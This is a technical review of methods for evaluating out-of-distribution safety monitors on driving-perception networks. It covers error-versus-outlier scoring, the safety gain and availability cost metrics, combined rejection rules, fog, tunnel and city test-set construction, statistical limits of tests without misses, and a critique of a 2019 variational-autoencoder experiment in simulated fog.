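Henriksson and colleagues count any network output on an outlier as an error. In the fog test, this raises the number of errors without a gate from 50 to 120. At a threshold of 0.5, 24 errors remain, so the gate appears to remove 96 errors instead of 29.5. The break-even point falls from 4.9 rejections per error to 1.5. If an error is as bad as three rejections, the gate would do more harm than good, but this way of counting makes it look like a clear improvement.

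In light fog, counting every unfamiliar image as an error can make the gate look much better than it is. In the experiment with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 was 91.9% accurate on the familiar images and the two sets were equally large, so this convention gives a risk of 54% before any rejection. The true risk may well have been lower, because the classes of the two sets overlap and the network could have labelled some of the outliers correctly.

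On the same curve, the risk stayed above zero as coverage approached zero, so the network was wrong about some of the images with the lowest anomaly scores. Engineers could remove those errors only by rejecting nearly every image.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Risk and coverage leave out what happens to the car. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three metrics that can include it. They give each frame a safety return S, which adds up how safe the moments after that frame are, and a mission return M, which adds up the progress the vehicle makes. Averaging over all test frames:

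safety gain = average of (S with the gate − S without the gate)

residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect network − S with the gate)

availability cost = average of (M without the gate − M with the gate)

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the network on its own. Choosing S and M is the difficult part. In the simplest version, S is 0 when the gate accepts a wrong output and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 when the gate rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. For the fog test at a threshold of 0.5, this gives a safety gain of 2.68%, a residual hazard of 1.86% and an availability cost of 10.5%. If S and M instead depend on whether a frame is an outlier, the same gate looks far better, with a safety gain of 8.6%, a residual hazard of 0.5% and an availability cost of 4.5%.

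Guerin and colleagues tested two gates on CIFAR-10 photographs, some with altered brightness, using a network that was 79% accurate on the unaltered ones. The first gate examined the network's inner layers, and the second used a separate network trained to compress and rebuild images. Judged by errors, the first gate had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154, while the second had 0.184 and 0.304. Dividing safety gain by the share of wrong outputs, and availability cost by the share of correct ones, gives the percentage of each that a gate rejected. The first gate rejected about 23% of both, no better than rejecting images at random. The second rejected 57% of the wrong outputs and 45% of the correct ones.

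For their driving case, Guerin and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and an emergency braking system relied on a network to detect people. The gate triggered a stop when image contrast was too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and damaged pixels, and scored the gate first by the network's errors and then by collisions.

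| What S and M measured | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The gate removed three-quarters of the hazard with little loss by the first measure, but by the second it prevented only half of the collisions and took away 80% of the time the car would have spent driving. That loss was so large partly because the first alarm ended the run, so one early false alarm cancelled all later progress. The safety figure is also uncertain because it rests on few accidents. They occurred in 15% of the runs, or about eight, and the gate prevented about four of them. Still, the frame scores did not show how restrictive the gate would be.

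### Should a gate catch outliers or errors?

Guérin and colleagues' later paper, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, also gives a practical reason for judging a gate by the errors it catches. Test images usually come with correct labels, so testers can check which outputs are wrong and count how many of those the gate rejects. In the fog test, the gate rejects 95% of the outliers but only 59% of the errors, and 19 of the 20.5 errors it lets through are on the highway.

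Scoring by outliers can also favour the wrong gate. Guérin and colleagues compared six gates in pairs across their 54 combinations of data set and network, and the rankings differed depending on whether they scored by outliers or by errors. Outside-the-Box, a gate that rejects inner-layer activity beyond the range recorded in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead for outliers. Focusing on errors also led them to build that gate without the training images that the network mislabelled, which raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

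Chow's rule provides a good argument against scoring the gate by errors. The rule depends on the probability of an error when the gate decides, before it is clear whether the output is correct. Suppose the network labels a lorry in fog correctly but gets similar frames wrong 30% of the time. If one error is as bad as ten rejections, rejecting that frame was the right decision, yet scoring by errors counts it as a false positive.

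This unfairness largely disappears over a large test that resembles the road. Lucky and unlucky frames appear in their true proportions, so the count correctly shows that rejecting fog removes one error for every 3.3 frames rejected. The argument for outliers is stronger when the test doesn't resemble the road. If the test fog was light and caused errors on 5% of frames, a gate that accepted it would score well. The car might then meet thick fog in which the network errs on 60% of frames, which the measured error count would not predict. A requirement to reject any fog outside the training domain doesn't depend on estimating that 60% in advance.

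A car that enters a fog bank needs correct outputs for many frames in a row. With an error rate of 30% per frame, the chance of ten correct outputs in a row is under 3% if errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chance would be higher, but one correct frame is still weak evidence that the car can keep relying on the network.

Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that could reconcile the two positions, although they consider it a different problem. It treats a set of images as unfamiliar if the network's accuracy on the whole set falls below a chosen limit. Testers could measure accuracy at several fog densities and require the gate to reject all images beyond the density where accuracy falls below that limit. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues, which shares authors with that paper, also keeps a role for outliers. A gate may catch errors well in rain but poorly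 at night, so the test should include every threat that the safety analysis identified.

Counting errors is the better way to score a gate on scenes that the test represents well, particularly if testers give more weight to dangerous errors. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for a 20 km/h one is less dangerous than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit. For scenes where nobody has a trustworthy error rate, testers should report outlier detection as a separate result. Outlier detection is a precaution, and the test report should also state how many correct outputs it rejects.

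### A rule that combines both

A gate can check for both likely errors and outliers, and two research groups worked out how to weigh them. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends Chow's losses to outliers. Let the loss be 1 for an error on a familiar frame, *a* for rejecting a familiar frame, *b* for accepting an outlier, and *c* for rejecting an outlier. Let *π* be the share of frames in service that are outliers. For a given frame, *r* is the probability that the output would be wrong if the frame is familiar, and *g* is the frame's likelihood among outliers divided by its likelihood among familiar scenes.

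Accepting then has an expected cost proportional to (1 − π) × r + π × g × b, and rejecting has one proportional to (1 − π) × a + π × g × c. Comparing the two gives the rule:

reject when r + (b − c) × π/(1 − π) × g > a

With no outliers, π is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Otherwise, the rule can reject a frame because the output is doubtful, because the scene is unfamiliar, or because the output is moderately doubtful and the scene moderately unfamiliar.

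Suppose both kinds of rejection have a loss of 0.1, accepting an outlier has the same loss as an error (b = 1), and r is 2%. In the fog test, where 1 frame in 11 is an outlier, the gate should reject a frame once it is about 0.9 times as probable among the outliers as among the familiar scenes. If only 1 frame in 1,000 is an outlier, this ratio has to reach 89. The choice of b is just as important. If only 30% of outputs in fog are wrong, b should be nearer 0.3 than 1, which raises the required ratio in the fog test from 0.9 to 4.

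The harms from different wrong decisions are hard to express in common units, so Franc and colleagues also formulated the problem with limits. Engineers set the largest acceptable false positive rate and miss rate, and minimise errors on the familiar frames that the gate accepts. The best score is again a weighted sum of r and g. On artificial data, a gate that used only the likelihood ratio had the best AUROC of three single-score gates, 0.88, and one that used only the error probability had the worst, 0.76. On OSCR, a metric that also credits correct labels on familiar inputs, the order was reversed. With limits of 30% on the false positive rate and 20% on the miss rate, a combined score reached a risk of 13.3% on accepted familiar inputs, compared with 15.7% for the likelihood ratio alone. The gate that used only the error probability could not meet the limits.

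Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived essentially the same rule and used it to explain a failure of softmax confidence. For example, a shape in the mist might have a 19% probability of being a lorry, a 1% probability of being a car, and an 80% probability of being something the network wasn't trained to recognise. A network trained only on lorries and cars has to divide all of its confidence between them, so even a perfect one would give "lorry" a confidence of 95%. The gate would then accept a frame that it should very probably reject, and no fixed confidence threshold solves this problem in general.

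The tester still has to estimate g without knowing the outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues offer one method that combines existing scores and needs only familiar data, and another that also learns from unlabelled data containing some outliers. The first method is limited by a result in *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024), which proved that with only familiar data and no assumptions about the outliers, no learning method can guarantee to come close to the best gate, however much data it has. This is because the same highway images don't reveal whether the outliers will be fog, city streets or something else, and the best gate differs in each case.

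Their own method learns g from labelled familiar images and unlabelled recordings from cars in use. A manufacturer could collect these recordings cheaply, but few would show the rarest scenes. A gate trained only on highway images may still work well, but claiming that it does requires an assumption about which scenes the car will encounter.

### One number for the whole curve

Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem et al., 2025) called AURC the foremost metric for this purpose. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) argued that it gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence.

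A single error with a low anomaly score can dominate the average risk. For example, if one of ten frames is an error and has the lowest anomaly score, the gate accepts it first. The risk is then 1 with one frame accepted, 1/2 with two, and so on down to 1/10 with all ten, for an average of 0.29. Moving the error to second place lowers the average by 0.10, to 0.19, while moving it from ninth to tenth place lowers the average by only 0.011.

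Traub and colleagues replace the risk with a generalised risk, the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of frames, including rejected ones. In the fog test at a threshold of 0.5, the generalised risk is 20.5/1,100, or 1.9%, the same as the simplest version of the residual hazard. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, changes by 0.01 for each place the error moves. They compared 13 scoring methods on six data sets, and the new metric substantially changed the methods' rankings on five of them.

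AUGRC seems the sounder choice for comparing methods in general, but for a car, the risk and coverage at the intended threshold are more informative than either area. A car uses one threshold, and every error with an anomaly score below it reaches the planning software, however far below the score is. An average over thresholds includes settings the car will never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a method that is better at coverages of 50% to 70% but worse at 80% can have the better area and still be the wrong choice for a system that operates at 80%. It also counts errors on critical classes separately, which would make sense for pedestrians.

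### The risk of the fallback

Every calculation so far has assumed a penalty for rejection, which on the road depends on the fallback. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong output leads to a crash once in 1,000 times and that hard braking, the fallback, does so once in 10,000 times. In the fog test, the expected number of crashes is 0.050 without the gate. With the gate, it is 0.035, of which 0.0205 comes from the remaining errors and 0.0145 from the 145 rejections. If hard braking instead causes a crash once in 2,000 times, the same gate with the same error counts gives a total of 0.093, and the car is safer without it.

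The risk added by rejecting a frame can also depend on the frames before it. Once the car has begun to slow down, rejecting the next frame adds little risk, so 95 consecutive rejections in one fog bank might amount to a single fallback, while 50 scattered rejections on the highway might trigger 50 fallbacks. Testers who know how the fallback responds should count fallbacks instead of frames, which could greatly raise or lower the break-even point of 4.9.

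Guerin and colleagues found a case in which rejecting a safe option created danger. A drone that has lost its position looks for a place to land, using a network that labels the ground below with categories such as road, building and grass. A gate examines each candidate zone again at higher resolution and rejects those that appear to contain a road or a building. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. Across 420 images, the gate appeared to remove 81% of the hazard when the researchers counted wrongly accepted zones, but 34% when they compared the places where the drone would come down. In some images the gate increased the danger by rejecting a good landing site when the alternative was worse.

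## Building outlier test sets for fog, darkness, tunnels and city streets

Outlier frames should differ from the familiar ones only in the condition under test. If the highway frames come from one camera and the fog frames from another, a gate can separate the two sets by colour balance alone and may still accept fog filmed with the first camera. Testers have five main ways to obtain outliers, and each leaves something uncontrolled.

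| Method | What stays the same | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay an effect on familiar frames | Place, traffic, camera, labels | Traces of the editing; side effects of real weather |
| Render new scenes | Whatever the tester fixes in the software | Rendered images don't look quite like photographs |
| Filter recorded footage by its tags | Labelling scheme, sometimes the camera | Place, traffic, season, driver |
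| Record one place in clear and bad weather | Place and viewpoint, roughly | Traffic, parked cars, camera mounting |
| Film in a fog or rain hall | Fog density, position of objects | Lighting, walls, missing sky, short distances |

### Overlaying fog on clear images

Fog scatters away part of the light from an object before it reaches the camera, and it adds scattered daylight of its own. The standard model for a single pixel is:

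I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

J is the pixel's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog and I is the resulting colour. d is the distance to the object in metres, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The coefficient β is larger for denser fog. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) applied this model to Cityscapes, a set of street images mostly from German cities. They defined visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is 2.996/β.

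At β = 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 m. For an object 50 m away, t is exp(−1.5), or 0.22, so the object keeps about 22% of its contrast. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 40 against a road surface of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the fog has a brightness of 220. The fog changes the car to 180 and the road to 193, which shrinks the difference from 60 to 13. At 10 m, the difference would still be 44. The overlay therefore hides distant traffic and leaves the road just ahead fairly clear, as real fog does.

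Changing β produces the same frame at several levels of severity. Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions of their images:

| β per metre | Visibility | Contrast kept at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 22% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 5% |

Even the lightest version meets the official definition of fog, which is visibility below 1 km. The clear image's labels remain valid at every fog density, so testers can find the density at which the network starts to fail and the density at which the gate starts to reject.

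The model simplifies real fog. It uses one fog colour for the whole image, which is generally valid only by day, because headlights and street lamps light night fog unevenly. It also assumes uniform density, whereas real fog often drifts in banks. The model needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows, but the distances in Cityscapes, which are estimated from pairs of cameras, have large gaps and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues filled the gaps by treating small patches of similar colour as flat surfaces. Where a distance is wrong, that part of the image is too clear or too foggy. *Curriculum Model Adaptation* reduced one such fault by using the labelled outlines of objects, and *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene* (2019) found that this generally kept the edges between near and far objects sharper.

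Sunlight causes a further problem for a gate trained on sunny highways. Sunny images have strong contrast and hard shadows, and the shadows remain after the fog overlay. Sakaridis and colleagues found that such images did not resemble real fog very well. For their high-quality set they kept only the 550 of 3,475 frames that had an overcast sky and a plausible fog colour. A tester whose familiar frames are all sunny can't make that selection without also changing the light. With sunny frames, the gate might react to the odd combination of haze and hard shadows, and accept real fog, which has no such shadows.

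There is some evidence that the overlay resembles real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues took a network trained on Cityscapes and trained it further on 498 of the synthetic images. On 101 photographs of real fog, the overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. But a gate may respond to small differences between synthetic and real fog that did no harm in training, so testers should confirm a result on real fog too. Those 101 photographs are a poor choice for this, because 51 came from a phone camera and 50 from the web, and a gate could reject them because of their cameras rather than the fog.

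Rain overlays can be just as misleading. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested gates on images of synthetic rain, which had drops on the lens, and images of real rain, which did not. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, one of their best gates rejected virtually all of the synthetic rain images but accepted about a third of the real ones.

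### Rendered scenes and fog halls

A simulator calculates the whole image from a three-dimensional model, so it can provide exact distances. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) added fog to rendered images, each showing a different scene, and judged the result by eye to be far more realistic than the fog on Cityscapes. Rendering also lets testers move the camera or build a street that nobody has filmed. But the familiar frames have to come from the same software, because a gate trained on photographs might reject every rendered frame, foggy or clear.

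Henriksson and colleagues met this condition in 2019 by rendering the sunny highway and the city streets in the same simulator, and by overlaying the fog on their highway test frames. They also proposed using a simulator to change one feature at a time and check whether the gate responds correctly. The gate should accept new colours on the surrounding cars but reject heavy fog or a gravel road if the designers have placed those conditions outside normal operation. Harmless changes are as important as outliers, because a gate that rejects anything slightly new would pass a test made up only of outliers.

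Fog halls use real droplets and a real camera. THI, a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany, describes a project with a rain simulator and a fog simulator, each 50 m long and set according to long-term weather measurements. Such a hall can repeat the same fog for every gate. It is too short to reproduce a lorry fading out at 100 m, because at β = 0.03 an object at the far end still keeps 22% of its contrast. The walls and lamps are also unfamiliar to a highway-trained gate, so testers should first film the same objects in the hall in clear air. If the gate rejects those frames as well, its rejection of the foggy frames is little evidence that it responds to fog.

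### Recorded drives, sorted by weather and time of day

Recorded footage captures the effects of bad weather on driving, including wet surfaces, spray and drivers who slow down. Testers can sort it with little effort if someone has already tagged it. The 2019 framework uses DR(eye)VE, a dataset that Palazzi, Abati and colleagues built to study where drivers look (*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, 2017). It contains 74 five-minute drives of 7,500 frames each, tagged by time of day, weather and landscape.

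Henriksson and colleagues used 120,000 frames of dry daylight driving for training and 127,500 for the familiar test set. The outliers are 75,000 frames of night driving and 60,000 of rain. At 7,500 frames per drive, these figures correspond to 16, 17, 10 and 8 drives. The last three match the counts of dry day, dry night and daytime rain drives in the half of DR(eye)VE that Palazzi and colleagues reserved for testing, if evening counts as day. Nine of the 17 familiar test drives would then be evening drives. If the light was already fading on some of them, a gate's reasonable decision to reject dusk frames would count as false positives. Both outlier sets mix town, country and highway, which makes it harder for a gate to succeed by recognising the type of road.

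Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected a much broader dataset, *BDD100K*, with 100,000 clips of 40 seconds from more than 50,000 rides, mostly in the United States. They tagged the frame at the tenth second of each clip with one of six kinds of weather, six kinds of scene and three times of day. The tagged images include 39,986 at night, 7,125 in rain and 7,888 in snow, but only 181 in fog. City streets appear in 61,960 images and highways in 24,987.

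With these tags, testers can change one factor at a time. They can train a gate on clear daytime highways, then test it on clear highways at night and, separately, on clear city streets by day. If they tested it only on city streets at night, they couldn't tell which change caused the rejections. Darkness alone can substantially reduce a detector's accuracy. A detector that Yu and colleagues trained on 30,000 daytime images scored 30.6 out of 100 on other daytime images and 23.6 on images from other times of day.

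Tags are coarse, however. The fog tag doesn't record visibility, and the border between "partly cloudy" and "overcast" is subjective. A network that Yu and colleagues trained to predict the weather and scene tags was right only 50% to 60% of the time on average, perhaps because such borders are unclear and some tags are rare. *Additional BDD100K Context Annotations* gives about 80,000 of the images 11 more detailed attributes, including precipitation, illumination, reflections and whether the windshield is clear. Testers can use these to distinguish rain from a dirty windshield.

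### The same place in clear and bad weather

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove the same Swiss routes in clear daylight and in bad conditions, then matched the frames by GPS position. The set contains 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night, each paired with a clear-daylight image. Every recording has only one adverse condition, and the team kept only the stretches where it was intense.

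The partners also improve the labels. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad image, then used the clear image and the video to fill in the rest, and marked the regions where they needed this help. In a set without partners, annotators may leave a pedestrian hidden by fog unlabelled. If the network also misses that pedestrian, the miss isn't counted as an error, and fog seems less dangerous than it is.

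Comparing a foggy image with its clear partner also shows what a gate has reacted to. ACDC's routes are mostly urban, so a gate trained on sunny highways may reject a foggy street because it is a street. If it also rejects the clear image, the fog may have played no part. Testers should therefore report how much the anomaly score rises from the clear image to the foggy one, along with the number of rejections.

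The pairs have a serious flaw for this purpose because the camera was behind the windshield in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in clear weather. Reflections and marks on the glass can therefore appear only in the fog, rain and snow images, and a gate could score well on fog by detecting them instead of the fog. The night images don't have this problem. The paired images also match only approximately, as *BTSeg* (2023) notes, and the traffic is different on each pass.

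Keser and colleagues handled part of the difficulty well. They trained their gates mainly on Cityscapes but added ACDC's clear training images to the reference images and its clear validation images to the familiar test set. A gate that rejected everything filmed in Switzerland with ACDC's camera would therefore have produced false positives. They did not, however, control for the windshield.

Difficult conditions can also occur together, such as rain at night. BTSeg describes the ACG benchmark, whose images Bruggemann and colleagues selected from four existing datasets to include such cases. It has 121 images of fog, 225 of rain, 276 of snow and 300 of night. Images with combined conditions are more realistic as a final check, but a failure on them is hard to trace to one cause.

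### Tunnels

Lighting and surroundings change within a second or two when a car enters or leaves a tunnel. Before the entrance, the camera's exposure is set for daylight, so the inside looks almost black and can hide a lorry just beyond the portal. Inside, lamps replace the sun, and walls and a ceiling replace the sky. At the exit, a camera that has adjusted to the dark records the outside as a white patch. Darkening a highway frame reproduces only the lower brightness. A renderer can build the tunnel, but it also has to simulate how the camera adjusts its exposure, or the jump in light will be missing.

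Recorded examples of tunnels are scarce. BDD100K has 206 images tagged as tunnels, about 0.2% of the set, and some may show the same tunnel. The tagged images will also show the interior far more often than the moment of entry. But each one comes from a clip with about ten seconds of video before it and thirty seconds after it, so testers can search the clip for the entry and exit.

Testers should score the transitions at a tunnel's entrance and exit separately from its interior. Suppose a car takes 12 seconds to drive through a 300 m tunnel at 90 km/h, and its camera records 10 frames a second and needs one second to adjust at each end. That gives 100 interior frames and 20 transition frames. A gate that rejects all the interior frames but none of the transition frames catches 83% of the 120. So does a gate that rejects every transition frame but misses 20 scattered interior frames. The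 second gate warns at the entrance, while the first warns only 25 m inside, after missing the entrance frames, where the image is worst.

Frames from the approach to a tunnel need their own label. Most of the image still shows an ordinary highway, so a rejection there would strictly count as a false positive. Yet that may be the most useful time to reject, because stopping inside a tunnel is dangerous. A fair report would include a plot of the anomaly score against time before and after entry, and would leave the approach frames out of both error rates.

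Shadows under bridges are a good control because they darken the image briefly but lack a tunnel's lamps and enclosed walls. A gate that rejects all of them is probably measuring brightness. Well-lit tunnels test for the opposite error, since a gate that measures brightness might accept them.

### City streets

City streets have no single parameter like β, so testers have to choose scenes that differ from the highway in layout and content by increasing amounts. A useful order might be an urban highway, an exit ramp, a wide suburban road, a quiet residential street and a busy crossing. Results for each would show where the gate begins to reject. The scenes should match the highway frames in weather, time of day and camera.

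A network can do well on unfamiliar streets. Yu and colleagues trained one detector on 30,000 images from outside city streets, including many that were not highways. It scored 24.9 on city images and 24.3 on the kinds of scene it was trained on. But a detector trained on 30,000 city images scored 29.5 on city images, so the lack of city training still lowered the first detector's score there by about 4.6 points.

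Keser and colleagues tested a narrower kind of change, new objects. They used Lost and Found, a set of real obstacles filmed on roads similar to those in Cityscapes, and Cityscapes images into which a generative model had painted unusual objects. The painted images leave the rest of the street unchanged, but a gate may detect the editing instead of the unusual object. Testers could check for this by painting in an ordinary car with the same model.

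### Leaks, tuning and outliers that are too easy

At 50 km/h, a camera recording 25 frames a second moves 56 cm between frames. If testers randomly split a drive's frames between training and test sets, almost every familiar test frame will have a near copy in the training set. The gate will give these test frames low anomaly scores, so its false positive rate will be much lower than it would be on a new highway. Testers should put all frames from a drive in the same set. ACDC uses a stricter split, with training, validation and test images from different places, and the selected frames in each recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 m apart. Some rides in BDD100K supply several clips, so splitting by clip can still put frames from one ride in both sets.

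Combining data sets creates other differences. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) used networks trained on Cityscapes and treated three other sets as outliers because they differed in country, camera setup or labelling guidelines. The images range from 2,048 × 1,024 pixels in Cityscapes to 1,408 × 376 in KITTI-360, which was recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany. This is a fair test of whether a gate copes with a new data set, but it can't show which difference the gate detected. Even the recording car can matter. Yu and colleagues' Cityscapes network mislabelled the lower part of BDD100K images, perhaps because it had learned the bonnet of the car that filmed Cityscapes.

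Labelling rules affect the error count. If one team labels a grass verge as terrain and another as vegetation, a network trained on the first team's labels will appear to make errors on the second team's images. A gate that rejects those pixels will then appear to improve safety. Matching class names, as Henriksson and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that the annotators drew the same borders.

Choosing an encoder by its performance on the test outliers is a form of tuning, even if nobody adjusts a threshold. Keser and colleagues compared more than a dozen image encoders with several ways of modelling their output. Their main tables show the two encoders from each family that performed best on the test outliers, and an appendix gives the full results. Part of the lead of the best of many candidates is usually luck, and a manufacturer choosing a gate in advance would not have those results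 to guide the choice. As with thresholds, it is safer to choose the gate on one kind of outlier and report its performance on another.

A test set can also be too easy to be informative. When Keser and colleagues changed objects and surroundings together, for instance by testing Cityscapes gates on Indian streets, most of the gates they reported made almost no errors. Such a test can expose a broken gate but can't rank good ones. Fog was more informative, since one gate missed 36% of the images at a light setting and none at a dense one. Testers can check whether a set is too easy by trying a trivial rule, such as rejecting every image with low average contrast. If that rule also separates the familiar images from the outliers perfectly, a sophisticated gate's success on the same images is only weak evidence of its quality.

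### How much a test without misses can prove

Suppose a gate with a threshold fixed in advance has no misses on 488 independent frames, the size of the simulated city set from 2019. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^488, which falls to 5% when p is 0.61%. So the test rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of frames gives roughly the same limit. A single miss would raise the limit to about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 frames without a miss.

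Testers must set the threshold before they see the scores. If they choose it afterward, they have used the outliers for tuning, and the calculation no longer holds.

The same limit applies to false rejections. If a system rejected none of 788 independent highway frames, the size of the 2019 test set, its true false rejection rate could still be 0.38%. At 10 frames a second, that is about 137 false rejections an hour.

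Frames from one drive are not independent because they share the same road, rain, camera and lens, so a gate that accepts one may accept thousands. The DR(eye)VE rain set has 60,000 frames. If they were independent, a test with no misses would mean a miss rate of at most 0.005%. But the frames come from only eight drives. If a drive counts as a failure whenever the gate misses anything important on it, the failure rate could still be as high as 31% even if none of the eight drives fails.

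The value of the frames lies between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between misses on the same drive. With 7,500 frames per drive and a ρ of 0.01, the 60,000 rain frames count as about 790 independent ones, which gives a limit of 0.38%. With a ρ of 0.1, they count as about 80, and the limit is 3.7%. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, but they could use the correlation between anomaly scores as a rough substitute or report the limit for several values of ρ.

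If there are misses, testers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole drives at random, with replacement, and recalculating the miss rate each time. Drawing single frames would make the result look far too certain. For the same reason, filming more drives reduces the uncertainty much more than taking more frames from each. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate per drive to 1% would take about 300 rainy drives on different days and roads, all without a failure.

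## Simulated driving images: trained on a sunny highway, tested on fog and city streets

In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues ran a simulated driving test using images from ESI's Pro-SiVIC simulator. Their gate, trained on a sunny highway, gave every foggy frame and every city frame a higher anomaly score than any sunny highway frame. Other researchers soon tested different gates on images from the same simulated highway, and some of those gates scored fog or city streets as more familiar than the sunny highway.

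### How a variational autoencoder scores a frame

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The code has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training frames, such as where the road and the sky usually are. It therefore tends to rebuild unfamiliar frames badly.

Henriksson and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which gives each frame a range of possible codes instead of a single one. It scores a frame x in four steps:

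1. The encoder, the compressing half of the network, outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code.
2. The software draws a code z at random from normal distributions with those means and spreads.
3. The decoder, the rebuilding half, turns z into a prediction of every pixel value.
4. The software adds a penalty for badly predicted pixels and a penalty for an unusual code.

The total is the anomaly score:

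anomaly score = average over z of [−ln p(x|z)] + KL

Here p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the actual pixels. If pixel errors are modeled as normally distributed with spread s, the first term is the sum of error²/(2s²) over all pixel values, plus a constant. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the frame's codes lie from the prior, the standard normal distribution assumed for codes in general. Each number in the code adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the KL term, which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.5.

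This total is always at least −ln p(x), where p(x) is the likelihood of the frame under the whole model. Its negative is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and training raises that bound for familiar frames. A frame can get a high anomaly score because it is improbable under the model or because the encoder produces a poor code for it. Both can happen with unfamiliar frames.

The pixel penalty usually dominates. Henriksson and colleagues shrank their frames to 320 × 192 pixels, which gives 184,320 colour values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with s = 0.1 and an error of 0.02 in every value, the pixel penalty is about 3,700, ignoring the constant. A code of 100 numbers that each add 2.3 would contribute only 230. This may be why Henriksson later described the score simply as the "recreation error" in his doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical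 Deep Learning* (2023).

Modelling choices can change the result. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) found that the likelihood of outliers depends on the choice of prior. It cites work by Bütepage and colleagues in which the assumed distribution of pixel values and the method of evaluating the likelihood also mattered. The 2019 driving paper doesn't specify any of these choices or the length of the code.

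### A perfect result on one simulated road

The table in the 2019 paper lists 7,629 training frames, but the text gives 8,413. The larger number may be the total number of highway frames. *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images* (Kratz, 2019), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology from the same research project, used 7,625 highway frames for training and validation. Adding the 788 test frames from the paper's table gives 8,413.

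In the plots, the scores for city frames are much closer to the highway scores than those for foggy frames are. This is probably because heavy fog changes the colour of most of the image, while a sunny city frame has the same light and sky as the highway and some of the same road surface.

Coverage at full anomaly detection was the only metric that differed between the two tests. It was equal to the share of familiar images in each test set, which was 788/(788 + 787) = 0.50 for fog and 788/(788 + 488) = 0.62 for city streets.

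Henriksson and colleagues did not connect the gate to a perception network, so they could not measure whether it improved safety. The simulator labels every pixel of its images, so they could have trained a segmentation network on the sunny highway and counted its errors on the frames the gate accepted and on those it rejected.

The familiar frames were also unusually easy to accept. According to Kratz, the simulated highway images came from a single run, so many test frames were probably very similar to training frames. The absence of false positives therefore shows only that the gate accepts frames from a road it was trained on. The test included no harmless changes, such as different barriers or a lower sun, so it didn't measure whether the gate would accept another sunny highway.

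### Would average contrast have caught the fog?

Henriksson and colleagues did not compare their gate with a simple rule, such as ranking frames by contrast. Fog lowers contrast, so this rule could detect it without a neural network. If the highest contrast among the clear frames is at most 1.5 times the lowest, and the fog at least halves the contrast of every frame, then every foggy frame has less contrast than every clear one, and the ranking gives an AUROC of 1. For example, if the standard deviation of brightness is between 40 and 60 in the clear frames, it is at most 30 in the foggy ones.

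Both conditions are plausible, since the clear frames came from one run and Kratz describes the fog as heavy. But the standard deviation might fall by less than half, because bright fog above a dark patch of nearby road adds contrast. The average difference between neighbouring pixels would be a safer measure, since the fog's brightness changes only gradually across an image.

Mosin, Staron and colleagues (2022) support this suspicion in *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images*, arguing that a gate can detect a change in weather or landscape from the colour and texture of the whole image. The fog result is therefore weak evidence for the autoencoder. The city result is somewhat stronger evidence, because sunny streets and sunny highways may have similar contrast, but a comparison of colours might still have separated them.

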